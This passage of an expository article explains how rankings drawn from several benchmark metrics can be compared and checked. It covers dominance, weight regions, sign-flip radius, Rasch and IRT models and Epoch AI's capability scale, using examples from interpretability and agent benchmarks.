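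With many metrics, dominance may leave almost all pairs of entrants unranked. If eight metrics each order two entrants at random, the chance that one dominates the other is only 1 in 128. In Ghosh and colleagues' results for four SAE designs, no design dominates another, so all six pairs are unranked.

An open pair still shows that the order depends on the weights. Removing doubtful metrics can settle some pairs. Without SCR and TPP, the two metrics Chanin advises against using, BatchTopK dominates JumpReLU, though the other five pairs stay open.

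Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, rank more pairs by comparing whole distributions of results. Their example gives the accuracy and training speed of two classifiers on four datasets.

| Dataset | Classifier C2 | Classifier C3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75, slow | 0.99, slow |
| 2 | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast |
| 3 | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast |
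| 4 | 0.96, slow | 0.75, slow |

C2 and C3 each win on two datasets, so neither dominates the other. But C3 has the same four results as C2 in a different order, except that its best accuracy is 0.99 instead of 0.96. Anyone who weights the datasets equally should therefore prefer C3, however they trade accuracy against speed. In general, the method ranks one classifier above another if the first has at least as high an expected value under every valuation that fits the metrics' scales, and a higher one under at least one valuation. Jansen and colleagues prove that the resulting front is never larger than the Pareto front.

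Their method assumes that a given result is worth the same on every dataset. If that holds for MIB's circuit-model distances, we can sort each method's eleven scores from best to worst and compare them position by position. EAP-IG-inputs is at least as good as EAP in the first ten positions, but its worst score is 0.22, which is worse than EAP's 0.18. Because of that one position, we can't rank either method above the other using only the order of the scores.

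### Sets of weights

A researcher can report which sets of weights make entrant A win, instead of choosing one set. The example below uses two invented entrants and three tasks.

| Entrant | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 50 | **63.3** |
| B | 74 | 62 | 53 | 63.0 |

With weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1, A has the higher weighted mean when

6w₁ > 2w₂ + 3w₃.

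All possible sets of weights form a triangle, with one corner for each task. A wins in the region around the corner for task 1. If task 3 has no weight, A wins when task 1 has more than a quarter of the weight, so A's region covers three quarters of that edge. If task 2 has no weight, A wins when task 1 has more than a third, so the region covers two thirds of that edge. The region therefore covers ¾ × ⅔ = ½ of the triangle. A has the higher plain mean and B wins two of the three tasks, but each wins with half of the possible sets of weights.

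Readers who know something about the weights can narrow the region. The difference between two weighted means is linear in the weights, so A leads throughout a region with straight edges if it leads at every corner. Suppose task 1 matters at least as much as task 2, and task 2 at least as much as task 3. The corners of that region are (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), where A leads by 6, 2 and 0.33 points, so A wins under all such weights. If the order of importance is reversed, A wins under only about 1% of them.

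With more tasks, a computer can estimate the share by drawing weights at random. To sample all sets of weights evenly, draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each task, take the negative of its logarithm, and divide each result by the sum of the results. With more than two entrants, one can report how often each entrant finishes in each place. *Robust measurement of innovation performances in Europe* (2019) calculates this "rank acceptability index" over preference models that fit what a decision-maker has already said. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), the benchmark specifies which sets of weights its users may request.

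The share of weightings under which A wins depends on how we choose to sample the weights. If nearly all the weight falls on one randomly chosen task, A wins about a third of the time. If the weights vary only slightly around equality, A always wins. If we sample all possible weightings evenly, A wins half the time, but the scores give us no reason to prefer this method.

Publishing the inequality avoids this problem, because readers can insert their own weights. Another option is the "sign-flip radius" defined by Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* It measures the smallest change from a stated set of weights that removes a lead. To find it, move weight from the task where the leader is furthest ahead to the task where it is furthest behind, then continue with the next-best task once the first has no weight left. In the example, moving 3.7 percentage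 points from task 1 to task 3 produces a tie. (Huang's radius is twice that, since it counts both the weight removed and the weight added.)

When MIB's eleven columns are weighted equally, moving 4 points of weight between them is enough to remove EAP-IG-inputs' lead over EAP, while removing its lead over EAP-IG-activations takes about 13. This radius, the smallest shift in weight that removes a lead, can be calculated without assuming a distribution of weights, but it depends on the starting weights.

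Some benchmarks already report whether their rankings change when scores are combined differently. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on investment banking work, recalculates its ranking with three other scales for weighting criteria by importance, and with the weight of each category of criteria tripled in turn. The Kendall correlation with the original ranking stays at 0.944 or above, and no model moves by more than one place. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which tests how prompts change the register of a model's answers, finds that the same four models stay on top under every combined score it tries, but that the order of the top three depends on the weights.

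### Latent-variable models

Latent-variable models treat scores as evidence of a hidden quantity, such as a student's ability in an exam. In the Rasch model, an entrant with ability θ succeeds on a task of difficulty δ with probability p, where

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ.

If A's ability is 1 higher than B's, A's odds of success are e ≈ 2.7 times B's on every task. Where B succeeds 10%, 50% or 90% of the time, A succeeds about 23%, 73% or 96% of the time. Task difficulty cancels out when we compare two entrants, so in theory the comparison doesn't depend on which tasks they took.

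Adding the same constant to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. Differences in ability are meaningful if one ability explains success on all tasks, tasks differ only in difficulty, and results are otherwise independent. Even then, the equal steps on the ability scale depend on how we write the formula. If we wrote the same model as p/(1 − p) = e^θ / e^δ and called e^θ the ability, it would fit the data equally well, but abilities of 0, 1 and 2 would become 1, 2.7 and 7.4.

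*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses a version for ratings that also subtracts a term for the rater's severity and one for the threshold of each rating category. A larger threshold makes the step up to that category harder. Nine language models rated social media comments on ten aspects of hate speech. On some questions the models largely agreed, yet the thresholds were out of order, so the categories didn't work as successive steps. One could check AxBench's ratings of 0, 1 and 2 in the same way.

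If all entrants answer the same questions, the Rasch model ranks them by their number of correct answers, so it changes the spacing but not the order. More flexible models can change both. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, use

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is a question's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and c is the success rate that even very weak models reach. Among more than 3,000 language models, 23% to 31% moved by over ten places compared with a ranking by accuracy. Questions with a larger a count for more, so this model also has weights. They reflect how well a question separates the models tested, which need not match its importance to anyone.

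Li and colleagues also found that one earlier system, which estimated up to 15 abilities from only 395 models, fitted badly on all five benchmarks. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that in the Rasch tradition, a poor fit is a reason to examine the questions, the raters or the concept rather than add parameters until the fit improves.

### Epoch AI's common scale

In December 2025, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, and Google DeepMind used a similar formula to combine whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model the score of a language model m on a benchmark b as

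score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α determines how quickly the score rises with capability.

Ho and colleagues fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, minimising the squared errors plus a small penalty that discourages extreme estimates. Two models can be compared even if they share no benchmark, because other models' scores link the benchmarks. The predictions stay the same if all capabilities and difficulties are multiplied by a constant and the slopes are divided by it, or if the same amount is added to every capability and difficulty. The researchers therefore fixed the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability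 of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which give expected WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

The result is an interval scale if the curve is right. Epoch AI says the current version of its index combines 41 benchmarks, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. It also says a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but other things people care about need not rise in proportion.

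Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two of similar difficulty would in effect double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same. The fit adds up one squared error per score, so two halves contribute two errors. They suggest fitting the answers to individual questions instead of benchmark scores, though many benchmarks don't publish those answers. Fitting answers would remove the effect of splitting, but a benchmark with 16,000 questions could then outweigh one with 200. Epoch AI's current method estimates the uncertainty of each capability but still takes one score per benchmark.

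### Can interpretability be one dimension?

Jansen and colleagues distinguish two reasons for using several metrics. The metrics may be imperfect measures of one hidden quality, or they may measure different things people want. A one-dimensional latent-variable model suits only the first case.

If one quality explains all the correlations between metrics, and metric i has a correlation of λᵢ with that quality, then metrics i and j have a correlation of rᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ. For any four metrics, this implies

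r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃.

If the λs are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, all three products are 0.30. If instead the first two metrics correlate at 0.7, as do the last two, and all other pairs correlate at 0.2, the products are 0.49, 0.04 and 0.04. All the correlations are still positive, but one dimension can't explain them.

One dimension works fairly well for general capability. Ho and colleagues' predictions explain an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. Epoch AI found median correlations of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 between benchmarks, both within and across categories. It warns that these correlations depend on the range of models tested, since newer and larger models tend to do better at everything.

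The same warning applies more strongly to SAEs, whose metrics agree moderately when comparing very different designs but hardly at all when comparing similar ones. Even the moderate agreement could come from a shared cause such as sparsity. If two metrics each correlate at −0.7 with L0 and are otherwise unrelated, they correlate with each other at 0.49. Automated interpretability and RAVEL also favour opposite ends of the L0 range, so a single quality can't raise both scores among SAEs that differ mainly in L0.

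Gordienko and colleagues describe single-peaked rankings as an ordinal counterpart to one-dimensional performance. Of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tested, 1,426 had such rankings in all 57 MMLU subjects. But a line on which every metric has one peak need not run from worse to better. For example, SAEs ordered by L0 may fit on such a line without either end being more interpretable.

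A latent-variable model can fit the scores well even if the common factor it finds reflects only how sparse the SAEs are or how recently they were trained. Researchers can test the factor by checking whether it persists among SAEs with the same sparsity (L0), and whether it predicts something outside the benchmark, such as how well people forecast a model's behaviour. Calling the factor "interpretability" overstates the evidence until it passes such tests.

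### A stated purpose

Weights are easier to defend when they reflect how someone will use the result. If a share π(x) of the intended work is of type x, and an entrant succeeds on a share p(x) of tasks of that type, its expected success rate is the sum of π(x)p(x) over all types. This is still an arithmetic mean, but each weight is now the actual or forecast share of the work that is of that type.

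Huang applies this to leaderboards for AI agents. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems, drawn unevenly from 12 code repositories. One agent solved 79.2% of the problems and another 78.8%. When every repository counts equally, they score 76.8% and 78.0%, so the order reverses. The first ranking shows which agent solved more of the published problems, and the second shows which would do better if work came equally from each repository.

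Neither ranking is secure. Huang compared all 45 pairs of agents in the top ten, giving each repository equal weight, and counted one agent as ahead only if its lead was at least 2 percentage points and the 95% interval excluded zero. Only five pairs had a stable order. The order of one other pair depended on the choice of weights, and the differences in the remaining 39 were too small or too uncertain. When Huang adjusted the intervals for making 45 comparisons at once, no pair had a clear winner.

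The purpose of a comparison also determines which costs and measurements count. On tau2-bench, a test of customer service agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the highest success rate of four systems, but o4-mini overtakes it if saving a dollar per attempt is worth more than about 5 percentage points of success. On AgentRewardBench, a test of judges for web agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first when human experts label the results, but GPT-4o ranks first when an AI judge does. Someone who wants agents that satisfy experts should use the experts' labels, however they weight the tasks.

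This approach can settle particular choices, but it can't produce one ranking for everyone because purposes differ. In MIB's results, EAP-IG-activations is better than the other two EAP methods in both columns that matter to someone looking for circuits in Qwen-2.5. For someone interested in hard science questions on Llama-3.1, EAP is the best of the three. These two users don't need to agree on how to weight the scores, as long as the benchmark publishes one for every task and model.

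Users should choose the purpose before looking at the scores, so that they don't pick one that suits their favourite method. They also need data that covers that purpose. One of the four agents in AgentRewardBench has no results for a group of visual web tasks, so comparing all four for a purpose that includes those tasks would require guessing the missing scores.

### Checking a published comparison

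Huang's procedure checks, in order, for missing data, disagreement between sources of labels, lack of precision, and dependence on the weights. It reports the first problem it finds. A similar check for interpretability results has five steps.

1. State the claim in terms of what the researchers measured, such as "model A's circuits have fewer edges on these 20 tasks". If the published claim is broader, look for evidence that connects the measurement to it.
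2. For each score, list the units, zero points, labels and baselines that would have been equally reasonable. Recalculate the result with at least one alternative.
3. Check whether one entrant dominates the other. If not, compare the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean where all scores are positive ratios, and the average rank. Where they disagree, find the tasks responsible and ask whether the intended use calls for totals, ratios or wins.
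4. Look for missing scores and near-copies among the tasks. Leave out each task in turn, and calculate how much weight would have to move to reverse the order.
5. Compare the lead with the variation between repeated tests and between separately trained entrants. Then check whether the metric gives the right answer in cases where the answer is known, since repeated tests can't reveal an error that they all share.
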